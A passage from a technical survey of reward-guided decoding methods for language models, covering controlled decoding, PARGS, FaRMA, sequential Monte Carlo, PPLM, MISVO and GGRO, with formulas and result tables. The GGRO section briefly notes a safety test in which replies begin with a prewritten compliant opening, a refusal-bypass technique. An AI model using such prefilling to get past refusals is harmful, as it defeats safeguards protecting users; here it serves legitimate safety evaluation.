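Zhou and colleagues compared the two scores on mathematics problems, using a guide with 1 billion parameters and frozen Llama models with 8 billion. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, Llama 3 solved 69.1% alone, 77.8% with the plain average and 78.4% with the exact score. On the harder MATH problems, Llama 3.1 solved 43.9%, 45.3% and 46.7%, in the same order. The exact score was only slightly more accurate than the plain average, but it changed the model's output distribution much less, with a KL divergence of 2.65 against 6.39 nats on GSM8K and 8.69 against 26.8 on MATH.

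A possible reason is that steering by the plain average strongly favours the better token when both are promising, but barely favours it when success is rare. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and a fragment leads to a correct answer with probability P, then A = 1 + P × (exp(β) − 1). At β = 10, with two tokens at P = 0.5 and P = 0.25, exact steering favours the better one by a factor of 2, while the plain average favours it by a factor of exp(2.5), or about 12. If the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.001, the factors are 9.6 for exact steering and only 1.09 for the plain average.

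The guide in *Q♯* predicts the whole distribution of the final reward, which gives A(t) for any β, so changing the steering strength requires no retraining. Zhou and colleagues also trained the guide on steered text, because a guide that has learned only from the frozen model's own text may be inaccurate on the unusual fragments that steering produces. They let the current guide steer the first part of an answer, let the frozen model finish it, and recorded the result. A second round of this training added about one percentage point of accuracy on validation problems.

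A toy task shows how much a single token can matter. The model must find a path through a star-shaped graph, but ordinary pretraining teaches it to pick the first node at random and then follow that path to the end, so with d paths it succeeds one time in d. Guides trained on either score raised this to nearly 100%, since they only had to correct the first step. Two fine-tuning methods, REINFORCE and a variant of DPO, did not stop the model from guessing the first node.

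### What existing methods use instead

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li's ARGS (2024) applies an ordinary reward model to the fragment as if it were a complete text, then takes the token with the highest score. This requires no new training.

Reward-Augmented Decoding, or RAD (Deng and Raffel, 2023), trains a scorer with squared error to predict the reward of the complete text from every prefix. The scorer processes text in one direction, so adding a token does not change its internal representations of the earlier text. It can store those representations and process only the new token.

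In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) train a value network to predict the plain average of the final reward under the frozen model. They offer two ways to train it. In the first, the frozen model completes many prompts, the reward model scores the results, and the network learns to predict each final score from every prefix. The second uses the fact that a prefix's average reward equals the average of the average rewards after each possible next token, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. The network learns to make its predictions satisfy this equation and uses the actual reward only at the end of a text. This method can learn from existing text, without new samples from the frozen model.

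The plain average exactly solves a different problem, which balances expected reward against KL divergence separately at each token. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that this per-token objective is more restrictive than the RLHF objective, which applies to whole texts.

Their results were better for blocks than for single tokens. When the reward was the length of the reply, token-level steering achieved a better trade-off between reward and divergence than PPO or DPO, but with a reward for helpful and harmless dialogue, it offered little improvement. Using the same value function to choose among blocks of text helped substantially, though best-of-N still did better, and smaller blocks generally did worse than larger ones. The value function picked the preferred reply in only 63% of test pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model it learned from. One token usually changes the expected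 reward less than a block does, so noise in the scorer probably does more damage at the token level.

A value function of this kind is, in theory, specific to one frozen model, because it averages over that model's continuations. But Mudgal and colleagues moved theirs from the smallest PaLM 2 model to two larger ones without retraining, and it performed about as well as best-of-N. They could also combine value functions. Steering for helpfulness made replies longer, and adding a negative reward for length prevented this but made the replies somewhat less helpful.

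PARGS, the method of Rashid and colleagues, trains a scorer on prefixes of preferred and rejected answers. It takes the first i tokens of each answer in a labelled pair and applies the usual Bradley-Terry loss, as if people had preferred one prefix to the other. With enough data, the difference between two prefixes' scores predicts how often answers beginning with one are preferred to answers beginning with the other. Rashid and colleagues prove that each next-token probability is proportional to a ratio of two reward-tilted distributions, one over texts of length i and the other over texts of length i − 1, so the generated text does not follow a single such distribution.

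*PITA* (Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) does not use a separate reward model. The frozen model completes the same fragment twice, once by sampling and once by always taking the most probable token. A preference label marks the better completion, and a small guide model learns to predict the probability that the sampled completion is preferred. The paper reports results comparable to *Q♯* with a known reward, and better than *Q♯* with a reward learned from preferences.

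### Can a full-text reward model judge fragments?

Rashid and colleagues prove that a reward model trained only on full texts may give fragments arbitrary scores. They treat the reward of a text as a sum of contributions from its tokens. Training on full texts determines the sum but not how it divides among the tokens, so many sets of fragment scores fit the training data equally well.

In their example, the reward model assigns zero to every token except the last, which receives the whole reward. This reward model ranks full texts perfectly. But in the token-level rule, it adds the same amount to every candidate until the last position, so the text follows the frozen model's probabilities almost to the end.

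The theorem establishes what training allows, but a trained network may behave differently. A fragment often resembles a short complete text, and a network that has learned to recognise rudeness in full replies will probably recognise it in half a reply. Quamar and colleagues measured how well partial scores predict final ones, using 50 dialogue prompts, blocks of 32 tokens and a general-purpose reward model trained on human preferences. The Pearson correlation between the partial and final scores was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third. Kendall's τ, which compares only rankings, rose from 0.42 to 0.84.

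These correlations are evidence against the extreme case in the theorem, but they support token-level steering less than they seem to. A high correlation after three blocks of a four-block reply is unsurprising, because most of the text is already fixed. Some prompts may also get low scores whatever the reply, which would raise the correlation across prompts without helping to choose between continuations of the same prompt. Quamar and colleagues do not say whether they compared continuations of the same prompt. The token-level rule has to distinguish between fragments that differ by a single token.

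Rashid and colleagues ran a small test in which two people compared 40 pairs of summaries, most of them cut short, and marked which one in each pair looked more promising. A full-text reward model agreed with them on 80% of the pairs of full summaries, but on only 50%, 43% and 50% of the pairs cut to a quarter, a half and three quarters of their length. There were about ten pairs at each length, fewer after removing ties, which is too few to distinguish a useless scorer from a mediocre one.

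### The PARGS experiments

The main experiments give better evidence, because they compare the text each scorer produces. Rashid and colleagues steered GPT2-large on summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR), Llama 2 7B on helpful and harmless dialogue (HH), and Zephyr 7B on the general instructions in UltraFeedback. The table gives the average reward over 100 samples, scored by a full-text reward model that PARGS did not use for steering. Scores are comparable only within a column.

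| Method | TL;DR | HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Controlled Decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.2 | 0.17 | 1.15 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |
| PPO | 2.41 | not tested | not tested |

On summaries, ARGS did much better than ordinary sampling, so a reward model trained on full texts can be useful for scoring fragments. PARGS, whose reward model is trained on prefixes, did better still and came close to PPO without changing GPT2-large's weights. On dialogue, the token-level methods differed little. PARGS was significantly better than ordinary sampling, but not significantly better than ARGS or Controlled Decoding.

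Best-of-10 was far ahead on both dialogue and UltraFeedback. The results were broadly similar with GPT-4 as an independent judge. It rated PARGS above best-of-10 on 55% of summaries, but on only 36% of dialogue replies and 29% of UltraFeedback answers, with some ties. It also rated DPO above PARGS on dialogue, by 59% to 27%. PARGS's wins over DPO on the other two tasks may partly reflect weak DPO training, since DPO scored below the model's ordinary samples on UltraFeedback.

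On English-to-German translation, ARGS lowered the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 31.7 to 29.4, while a greedy version of PARGS raised it to 33.2. Both changes are smaller than the uncertainties of about 3.5 points.

PARGS calls the reward model ten times for each token. Rashid and colleagues estimate that this adds 4.3 times the frozen model's computation with GPT2-large, and 0.47 times with the larger Llama 2. Best-of-10 adds 9 times the frozen model's computation. The estimate for PARGS counts only one token's worth of work per call, which suits a one-directional scorer like RAD's. The DeBERTa model in these two experiments processes text in both directions, so it must reprocess the whole fragment whenever a token changes. The real overhead was therefore probably much higher.

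### Scoring every candidate in one call

*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reduces this computation with a scorer called FaRMA. FaRMA has the architecture of a language model but outputs a reward for each possible next token instead of a probability. One call per position therefore scores the entire vocabulary.

FaRMA also scores fragments differently, by the best final reward they can lead to. Its training alternates between applying the Bradley-Terry loss to pairs of full texts and moving a fragment's score toward the highest score that any next token would give. The second step, repeated over many fragments, passes the reward of the best ending back to the beginning of the text.

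The paper supports this choice with counterexamples to other scorers. In one, a fragment leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, while another always leads to 4. Controlled Decoding scores them 0 and 4, so it prefers the fragment that cannot reach the best answer. PARGS can make the same mistake when the best answer shares its opening with two bad answers, because that opening may lose two of its three comparisons in the training data.

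The paper concludes that a value function should not depend on the frozen model. That follows if the aim is the highest possible reward, but it conflicts with the reward-tilted distribution. The exact score for the gamble between 6 and −6 is 5.3 at β = 1 and 1.7 at β = 0.1, so whether it beats a guaranteed 4 depends on the strength of steering. Using the maximum also gives full credit to an ending that the frozen model would almost never write. The maximum is also sensitive to errors, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be an overestimate.

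FaRMA still performed well. The table gives its results on summaries, with Llama 3.2 1B as both the frozen model and the starting point for the reward model.

| Method | Average reward | Time for 100 summaries (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.98 | 2 |
| Controlled Decoding | 1.15 | 29 |
| ARGS | 1.46 | 32 |
| PARGS | 1.56 | 31 |
| FaRMA | 2.05 | 5 |
| DPO | 2.08 | 2 |
| PPO | 2.05 | 2 |

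FaRMA made about 107 model calls per summary, compared with 642 for PARGS. On dialogue with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it scored 1.80, between DPO at 1.73 and PPO at 1.92, though these differences are within the margin of error. A FaRMA model half the size scored 1.41.

Reusing a score also saves time. *FastGuide* (Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal, 2026) steers diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked text and can fill in its tokens in any order. It also adds a reward term to each token's score, but computes that term once for several tokens. This made steering up to 4.4 times faster with similar rewards.

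### How small errors build up

The token-level rule uses a score at every position, so a slight but consistent error can have a large effect on a long text. Rohatgi and colleagues show this with a frozen model that writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and a target that excludes every text containing a *c*. With correct steering, the model would write *a* and *b* equally often. If the estimate of A(t) is 10% too high when the fragment ends in *a* and exact otherwise, the steered model writes *a* 52.4% of the time.

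This is hard to notice in a short text. Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, measures the effect on whole texts. It is about 0.19 for texts of 100 letters, 0.55 for 1,000 letters and 0.98 for 10,000, where the steered texts hardly overlap with the correct ones. In general, an error of ε per position produces a distance of at least order ε√n over n positions, until it approaches its maximum of 1.

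This problem arises only when the error differs between candidates. If every estimate were 10% too high, the softmax would cancel the error. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that errors do not build up if the estimates are the exact values for some other reward. The steered text then follows that other reward, but it is no further from the intended target than the estimates are from the correct values. Scorers fitted separately to each fragment do not have this guarantee.

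A delayed estimate can be worse than a noisy one. In another of their examples, the estimate is always the correct value for the text one token earlier. It is never wrong by more than a factor of two, but it gives every candidate for the next token the same score, so steering has no effect. The estimate does show whether the previous token was a good choice, but an algorithm can use that information only if it can discard text it has already written.

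### Carrying several partial texts at once

Sequential Monte Carlo keeps N unfinished texts and regularly replaces the poor ones with copies of the good ones:

1. Start N texts from the same prompt.
2. Extend each by one token sampled from the frozen model.
3. Give each text a weight, the estimate of A for the longer text divided by the estimate for the text before the new token.
4. Draw N texts from this set at random, with replacement, in proportion to their weights.
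5. Repeat until the texts are complete, using exp(β × actual reward) in place of the last estimate.

In the three-caption example with ten texts and β = 1, nine texts will typically begin with "A" and one with "Two" after one word. The value of A is 1.57 for the word "A" and 7.39 for "Two", so the one text beginning with "Two" has 34% of the total weight, the share that the tilted distribution requires, and gets 3.4 copies on average.

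Multiplying the weights along a text cancels every intermediate estimate and leaves exp(β × actual reward) divided by a constant. With enough texts, the method samples from the reward-tilted distribution even if the estimates are poor. Poor estimates increase the number of texts it needs, since they may eliminate a good text before its reward becomes clear.

In 2024, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues adapted sequential Monte Carlo to language models. Their method, twisted sequential Monte Carlo, learns a scoring function for each position so that partial texts of every length follow the tilted distribution. They used it mainly to estimate the normaliser Z. AdaBeam also keeps several unfinished texts, but it always selects the highest-scoring ones, while sequential Monte Carlo can also keep lower-scoring ones. Rohatgi and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Puri and others as evidence that such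 sampling is more robust to an imperfect scorer than searching for the maximum.

After many rounds of copying, most of the surviving texts may descend from the same early fragment, and if that fragment contains a mistake, the method cannot go back and fix it.

### Backtracking

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a simpler scorer, a verifier that only decides whether a fragment can still become a valid text. Even this can greatly reduce the number of calls to the frozen model. Suppose the model writes random bits and only a string of 20 zeros is valid. On average, generating complete strings until one passes takes about 21 million calls, while checking each bit as it appears and redrawing it if it is wrong takes 40.

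Even a perfect verifier doesn't give the right distribution. Suppose three random bits must include at least one 0. The seven valid strings should each have probability 1/7. Checking bit by bit accepts 11 and then forces a 0, so 110 has probability 1/4 and every other valid string has probability 1/8. This happens because the verifier only checks whether 11 can be completed, so it doesn't lower the probability of 11 to account for the half of its completions that fail.

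Trained verifiers also make mistakes, and the frozen model can get stuck after an unusual fragment. Botta and colleagues therefore erase the last several tokens when the verifier rejects a text, and rewrite them with the frozen model's most probable choices. This improved accuracy, diversity and efficiency when a code model wrote test cases for Python functions.

Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB, makes backtracking part of an exact sampling method. It treats generation as a random walk that can add a token or delete the last one. Half the time, the walk stays where it is. Otherwise, from a fragment t, it adds token v with weight p(v | t) × A(t v) or deletes the last token of t with weight A(t). Both weights use estimates of A.

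With exact values, the weights for adding a token sum to A(t), so the walk is equally likely to move forward or back. If the estimate for t was too high, its continuations look worse than expected and the walk is more likely to move back, so later tokens can correct an earlier choice.

In the long run, the walk visits each complete text y in proportion to p(y) × exp(β × r(y)). Each complete text has only one link to the rest of the tree of fragments, and that link's weight is computed with the actual reward, so errors in the estimates change how often the walk visits incomplete texts but not the relative frequencies of complete ones.

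VGB takes many more steps than ordinary generation. For a text of n tokens, if the estimates are within a constant factor of the truth, it needs on the order of n² steps to approach its long-run distribution, and it must run about n times to end on a complete text. A modification reduces the total to about n². A 500-token text would then take 250,000 steps, before constant factors, while ordinary generation takes 500. Rohatgi and colleagues suspected that n² steps might be unavoidable for algorithms of this type, and in 2026 Golowich and colleagues proved a lower bound that applies to every algorithm.

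In the VGB experiments, the walk stopped at its first complete text, which is much faster but can bias the result. On the task with three letters, VGB came closer to the target than ordinary token-level steering, and its advantage grew with length. When a small Qwen model wrote Python test cases, VGB matched the target distribution of output lengths better, with an error of 70 compared with 92, but matched the types of test case slightly worse. These tasks had rules that a text either satisfies or breaks, so they do not test how backtracking performs with a learned preference reward.

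## Adjusting hidden states and using reward gradients

Token-level steering reweights probabilities that the frozen model has already computed. A reward can also be used to adjust the hidden states that produce those probabilities. A small shift in a hidden state changes the probabilities of the whole vocabulary, so the reward model does not have to score every candidate token.

### Sending gradients through the language model

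PPLM, the 2019 method of Dathathri and colleagues, changes what GPT-2 has stored about the text so far. For every token it has processed, each layer of GPT-2 stores two vectors, a key and a value, and later tokens depend on earlier ones only through these vectors. Before each new token, PPLM works as follows:

1. Run GPT-2, and use a small attribute model to estimate the log-probability that the text has the desired topic or sentiment.
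2. Compute the gradient of this log-probability with respect to the stored keys and values. The gradient is the direction of change that increases it fastest.
3. Move the keys and values a small step in that direction.
4. Repeat these steps, three to ten times in all, and sample the next token from the resulting probabilities.

The score for a topic's word list is the logarithm of the total probability GPT-2 gives to the listed words as the next token. Raising this score also made related words outside the list more probable. In one passage steered toward science, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before "laws", the first word from the list. The sentiment classifier takes GPT-2's hidden states as input, so the gradient can pass directly from the classifier into GPT-2.

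Two safeguards keep the text close to GPT-2's ordinary output. The gradient includes a small KL penalty, and the final probabilities are a weighted geometric mean of the steered and unsteered ones, typically proportional to steered⁰·⁹ × unsteered⁰·¹.

Human raters judged whether the passages had the right topic or sentiment and rated their fluency from 1 to 5. The ranked rows of the table cover only the highest-scoring samples from batches of ten.

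| Method | Right topic | Fluency (topic) | Right sentiment | Fluency (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary samples | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Ordinary samples, ranked | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Steered samples | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Steered samples, ranked | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

Gradients were far more effective than ranking samples at steering GPT-2 toward the target topics, which it seldom wrote about unprompted. For sentiment, ranking alone worked about as well as gradients and kept the text more fluent. Dathathri and colleagues explain that GPT-2 already produced passages with the right sentiment fairly often, so there were more suitable samples to select from.

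They also steered GPT-2 away from toxic text. When the prompts were trigger phrases designed to provoke racist output, steering reduced the share of toxic passages from 63.6% to 4.6%. On three ordinary prompts that named ethnic or religious groups, toxicity fell for two and rose slightly for the third.

Each update needs a forward and a backward pass through GPT-2, which makes PPLM slow. *Every picture tells a story* (2022) mentions this considerable overhead and uses a later variant that replaces the gradient steps with small trained modules. ZeroCap keeps the gradient steps and guides them with CLIP scores.

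*Latent Reward Steering* (2026) builds on this approach but avoids the backward pass through the language model. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a hidden state as a list of features that are mostly zero. A reward model scores the features, gradient steps adjust them to raise the score, and the method adds the resulting change to the hidden state. It does this only at tokens that a separate rule selects.

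### Oversteering

A larger step size in PPLM strengthens the attribute, but too large a step degrades the text. With the prompt "The potato" and the topic science, a step size of 0.01 produced a readable passage about research on potatoes. At 0.05 and 0.1, the output ended in the word "experiment" repeated many times. Pushing the hidden states so far that the text degrades is called oversteering. Dathathri and colleagues reduced it by stopping the updates after 20 tokens, or by changing only the keys and values of the five most recent tokens.

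The usual explanation is that a model's later layers have learned to process only the kinds of hidden state that ordinary text produces. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) reports that a steering vector often has to be at least as long as the hidden state to have the desired effect. In the paper's method, a second model trained on natural hidden states moves steered ones back toward them. This gave a better trade-off between fluency and the strength of the desired concept, which supports the explanation.

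Much of the evidence on oversteering comes from vectors trained once and reused for many prompts. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) measured a coherence score of 49.3 with such vectors and about 88 when a prompt asked for the same behaviour. In *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), the effect of steering levelled off at high strength while repetition became much worse. Oversteering can also make responses longer. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method increased the average response from about 360 tokens to 1,000 when steering a model strongly toward compassion.

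The best steering strength is hard to find in advance, and *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes current practice as ad hoc tuning. The loss of coherence from steering is also easy to miss. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that standard measures of knowledge and fluency do not predict it.

### Learning the shift from scored samples

Entesari and colleagues designed Minimally Invasive Steering Vector Optimization (MISVO) to increase the reward while limiting oversteering. MISVO changes only the last hidden state, from which the final layer computes each token's score, or logit. It adds a separate vector at each position in the response. The vectors start at zero, and MISVO optimises them afresh for every prompt:

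1. Sample K responses with the current vectors in place, and score each complete response with the reward model.
2. Subtract from each response's reward the average reward of the other K − 1 responses.
3. Adjust the vector at each position to make the tokens of above-average responses more probable there, and those of below-average responses less probable.
4. Pull the vectors back by an amount that depends on a penalty.
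5. Repeat N times, and return the highest-scoring of all K × N responses.

Steps 2 and 3 are a form of REINFORCE, a standard way to estimate the gradient of an average reward from samples. If W is the weight matrix of the final layer, with one row for each token, the estimate for position t is

gₜ = average over the K responses of (reward − average reward of the others) × (row of W for the sampled token − average row of W under the steered probabilities)

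The four caption draws used earlier for soft best-of-N were two park captions with reward 0, a dog caption with reward 1 and a frisbee caption with reward 2. After step 2, their values are −1, −1, 0.33 and 1.67. The frisbee caption begins with "Two" and the others begin with "A", so the first vector moves toward "Two" and away from "A". If the frisbee caption had not been sampled, nothing would have pushed the vector toward "Two" specifically.

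This estimate uses only the value of the reward, so the reward can come from a scorer without a usable gradient, such as a program that runs tests. The estimate also needs no backward pass through the frozen model's other layers.

The vectors depend on position, not on the preceding words. The fourth vector, for example, is the same after "Two dogs chase" and after "A dog on", although the two texts need different continuations. This is one reason MISVO can only approximate the reward-tilted distribution.

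### Why the penalty uses Fisher information

The KL divergence measures the vectors' effects on the token probabilities. The squared length of each vector would be the simplest penalty, but vectors of equal length can have very different effects on those probabilities.

For the earlier unfinished caption "Two dogs chase a", the frozen model assigns probabilities of 0.6 to "ball", 0.3 to "cat" and 0.1 to "frisbee". In a simplified example, the last hidden state has only two numbers. Increasing the first number by 1 raises all three logits by 1. Increasing the second number by 1 lowers the logit of "ball" by 1, leaves "cat" unchanged and raises "frisbee" by 1.

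| Vector added | Changes in logits | New probabilities | KL divergence | Fisher penalty | Half the squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +1, +1, +1 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | −1, 0, +1 | 0.28, 0.38, 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.5 |

The first vector has no effect because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. The second more than triples the probability of "frisbee". A length penalty is the same for both vectors, while the Fisher penalty is zero for the first.

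The Fisher penalty is half the variance of the logit changes under the frozen model's probabilities. To see why, let δ be the change in each token's logit and p the frozen model's next-token distribution. The exact divergence is

KL = (average of δ under the steered probabilities) − log(average of exp(δ) under p)

For small changes, the first term is approximately the mean of δ under p plus its variance, and the second is approximately the mean plus half the variance. Subtracting leaves half the variance. In terms of the steering vector u, this is

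½ uᵀFu, where F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the token probabilities are to a small shift in each direction. MISVO estimates F from the first K responses, which come from the unsteered model, and then keeps it fixed. Entesari and colleagues prove that, for small vectors, the gradient of this penalty closely matches the gradient of the KL divergence for the whole response.

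The approximation can fail badly for large shifts. Suppose a token has probability 0.001, and steering raises its logit by 10 while leaving the others unchanged. Its probability rises to 0.96 and the true KL divergence is 6.4 nats, but the Fisher penalty is only 0.05. Entesari and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty gives no guarantee for large interventions.

### What MISVO achieved

Entesari and colleagues tested MISVO on four frozen models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters. One task used 500 prompts from SHP, a dataset of human preferences, with a 0.6-billion-parameter reward model. The other used 120 Python problems from MBPP+, and the reward was the share of unit tests passed. Each method generated 256 responses per prompt with the two smaller models and 1,024 with the two larger ones.

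The main competing method was AISP, which Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models*. AISP adds random noise to the last hidden state at each position and generates a response from each noise sequence. It then moves the centre of the noise toward the sequences whose responses received high rewards, and repeats the process.

The table gives the average reward of the best response found. For MBPP+, it shows the better of two AISP settings.

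| Model | SHP, best-of-N | SHP, AISP | SHP, MISVO | MBPP+, best-of-N | MBPP+, AISP | MBPP+, MISVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 8.70 | 9.09 | 9.29 | 70.3% | 67.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9.10 | 9.27 | 9.56 | 73.9% | 74.2% | 76.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.78 | 11.07 | 10.80 | 73.3% | 70.8% | 73.3% |
| Phi-4 14B | 9.81 | 10.00 | 10.25 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Entesari and colleagues report the highest mean reward in six of the seven settings, but one is a tie with best-of-N. The gains on MBPP+ are small compared with the variation between runs, which reached 2.7 percentage points for MISVO.

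On SHP, the reward model that guided the search also graded the results. The only other quality scores measured repetition within a response and its similarity in meaning to the prompt. MISVO and best-of-N scored similarly on both, but these scores do not measure whether people would prefer MISVO's responses. On MBPP+, the tests are a more objective reward, but they also both guided the search and graded the results.

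The AISP experiments are a reason for caution about treating higher rewards as evidence of better responses. Kanai and colleagues found that AISP earned higher rewards than best-of-1,024 in all twelve of their settings, but the difference was smaller when they used GPT-4 as an independent judge. AISP won more of GPT-4's comparisons than best-of-N in nine settings, tied in two and won fewer in one. With Llama 3 on helpful and harmless dialogue, for example, AISP had the higher reward under one reward model, but each method won 41% of GPT-4's comparisons.

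Entesari and colleagues also measured how far steering moved the 1.2-billion-parameter model on 100 SHP prompts. They computed the KL divergence on texts written by the frozen model, so the figures only approximate the divergence of whole responses. The divergence was 47.5 nats with the Fisher penalty, 162.2 with no penalty and 303.9 with AISP. Steering with the Fisher penalty also reached a higher reward than steering without a penalty, 9.60 compared with 9.31.

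A penalty on vector length held the divergence to 0.92 nats, but the reward was only 8.39, below best-of-256's 8.89. This penalty was probably too strong. A fair test of the Fisher penalty's advantage would compare the two penalties at several strengths.

MISVO is minimally invasive only compared with similar methods. Its divergence is 47.5 nats, while that of best-of-256 is at most 4.6. The experiments used β = 1, so the objective subtracts one unit of reward for each nat. By that standard, MISVO's divergence is large relative to the gains in the table. This may be because the penalty underestimates large shifts, or because the noisy updates don't get close to the best vectors.

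MISVO also took about twice as long as best-of-N and used roughly three times as much GPU memory. With the 1.2-billion-parameter model, it took 49 seconds per prompt, compared with 24 for best-of-256. Best-of-N could therefore draw about twice as many samples in the same time, but Entesari and colleagues did not run that comparison.

### Inserting tokens chosen by a gradient

A reward model's gradient can also suggest words for the frozen model to continue from. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, apply this idea at points where the model is uncertain. Their method, GGRO, measures uncertainty by the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is high when many tokens have similar probabilities. It builds a response in segments:

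1. The frozen model writes its most probable tokens until the entropy exceeds a threshold. This completes the first version of a segment.
2. The reward model scores the text. Its gradient estimates, for each token in the vocabulary, how much the reward would rise if that token replaced the first token of the segment.
3. GGRO puts the token with the highest estimate, called a nudging token, at the start of the segment, and the frozen model writes the rest again.
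4. After repeating this for up to eight versions, GGRO keeps the version with the highest reward and begins the next segment.

The estimate in step 2 is rough, because a gradient describes very small changes and replacing a word is a large one. GGRO scores each new version and can always keep the original, which limits the damage from a bad estimate. A nudging token may be one the frozen model would almost never choose, so GGRO can produce text that best-of-N is unlikely to sample.

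The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B with a reward model of the same size. The harmful requests come from HEx-PHI. Each reply starts with a compliant opening written in advance, a known way to bypass a model's refusals. SEA is an earlier method that uses reward gradients to change the logits of a whole response.

| Method | Harmful replies | Refusals of harmless requests | Helpfulness (1–10) | ARC-Challenge accuracy | MMLU-Pro accuracy |
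|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 54.0% | 6.0% | 8.03 | 84.0% | 44.1% |
| ARGS | 43.1% | 4.0% | 8.12 | 92.0% | 51.4% |
| Best-of-64 | 34.3% | 0.4% | 8.67 | 92.8% | 52.5% |
| SEA | 42.2% | 2.0% | 7.34 | 87.8% | 49.9% |
| GGRO | 26.2% | 3.6% | 8.75 | 94.3% | 54.0% |

These measurements are more independent than MISVO's. A separate safety classifier identified harmful replies, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated helpfulness, and the reasoning questions have known answers. GGRO's clearest advantage is on safety, though it refused more harmless requests than best-of-64. In direct comparisons of helpfulness, GGRO won 45.3% of the time and best-of-64 won 44.7%. On reasoning, GGRO correctly answered only one or two more questions than best-of-64 out of 100 on ARC-Challenge, and about three more out of 210 on MMLU-Pro.

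When Lin and Zhang replaced the gradient with ordinary sampling of segments, the share of harmful replies rose from 26% to 38%, while MMLU-Pro accuracy fell only from 54.0% to 52.9%. The gradient probably matters most for safety because sampling rarely produces a refusal after a compliant opening. With a 3-billion-parameter model and a weaker reward model, GGRO still produced fewer harmful replies than best-of-64 (59.4% compared with 65.9%), but the two methods' average scores on helpfulness and reasoning were nearly the same.

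The number of insertions depends on the threshold. On 100 harmful requests, nudging tokens made up 9.7% of the text at the threshold chosen for the safety tests. A higher threshold reduced this to 3.1%, but the model gave harmful replies to 38% of the requests. GGRO was faster than best-of-64 on long answers but slower on short dialogue replies. For 100 MMLU-Pro questions, GGRO took 367 minutes and best-of-64 took 1,293.

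### What each method needs

PPLM needs an attribute model whose gradient can pass into the language model's hidden states. A sentiment classifier trained on one model's hidden states therefore cannot be reused directly with another model. MISVO and AISP need only a numerical reward for complete responses from the reward model, but they require access to the language model's last hidden state and final layer.

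GGRO needs the frozen model's next-token probabilities and a differentiable reward model, and it does not change hidden states. The gradient ranks tokens from the reward model's vocabulary, so the two models must share a vocabulary or have a way to translate between their vocabularies. Lin and Zhang paired Llama models with reward models built on Llama, and a Qwen model with one built on Qwen.

CLIP is differentiable, but GGRO could not use CLIP's gradient directly to select GPT-2 tokens because the two models tokenize text differently. MISVO would avoid this problem because it needs only a score for each finished caption.

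## CLIP scores guiding generation

A text-only language model can describe an image if CLIP scores how well the model's candidate words match it. The image then influences the caption only through these scores. In *ZeroCap*, Tewel, Shalev and colleagues (2021) built a captioner this way from GPT-2 and CLIP without training either.

### ZeroCap step by step

ZeroCap keeps PPLM's gradient steps on GPT-2's stored keys and values. But a gradient cannot pass from CLIP into GPT-2 as it does from PPLM's classifier, because CLIP and GPT-2 split text into different tokens. ZeroCap therefore uses CLIP only to compute a target for the next token, and the gradient passes through GPT-2 alone:

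1. GPT-2 starts from a prompt such as "Image of a" and computes its next-token probabilities. ZeroCap keeps the 512 most probable tokens.
2. ZeroCap adds each of these tokens to the caption so far, and CLIP scores the 512 fragments against the image.
3. A softmax at temperature 0.01 turns the scores into a target distribution. Tokens outside the 512 get a target of zero.
4. The loss has two terms. One is the cross-entropy between the target and GPT-2's distribution, which falls as GPT-2 gives more probability to tokens with high CLIP scores. The other, with a weight of 0.2, holds GPT-2 near its original prediction.
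5. Five gradient steps on the stored keys and values reduce the loss. GPT-2 then produces the next token, and the whole procedure starts again for the one after it.

Dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.01 multiplies them by 100, the maximum scaling factor allowed in CLIP's training. If one fragment scores 0.02 higher than another, its token gets exp(0.02/0.01) ≈ 7.4 times the weight. A gap of 0.05 gives a factor of about 148.

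ZeroCap's target distribution leaves out GPT-2's probabilities, so it differs from the reward-tilted distribution. Suppose the only candidates are "dog", with a weight of 0.6 under GPT-2, and "canine", with a weight of 0.01, and CLIP scores "canine" 0.02 higher. Tilting at β = 100 would give "canine" a probability of 11%, but ZeroCap's target would give it 88%. GPT-2's probabilities still affect the captions through the choice of 512 candidates, the second loss term and the small number of gradient steps. Even so, the target may help explain the unusual vocabulary of ZeroCap's captions.

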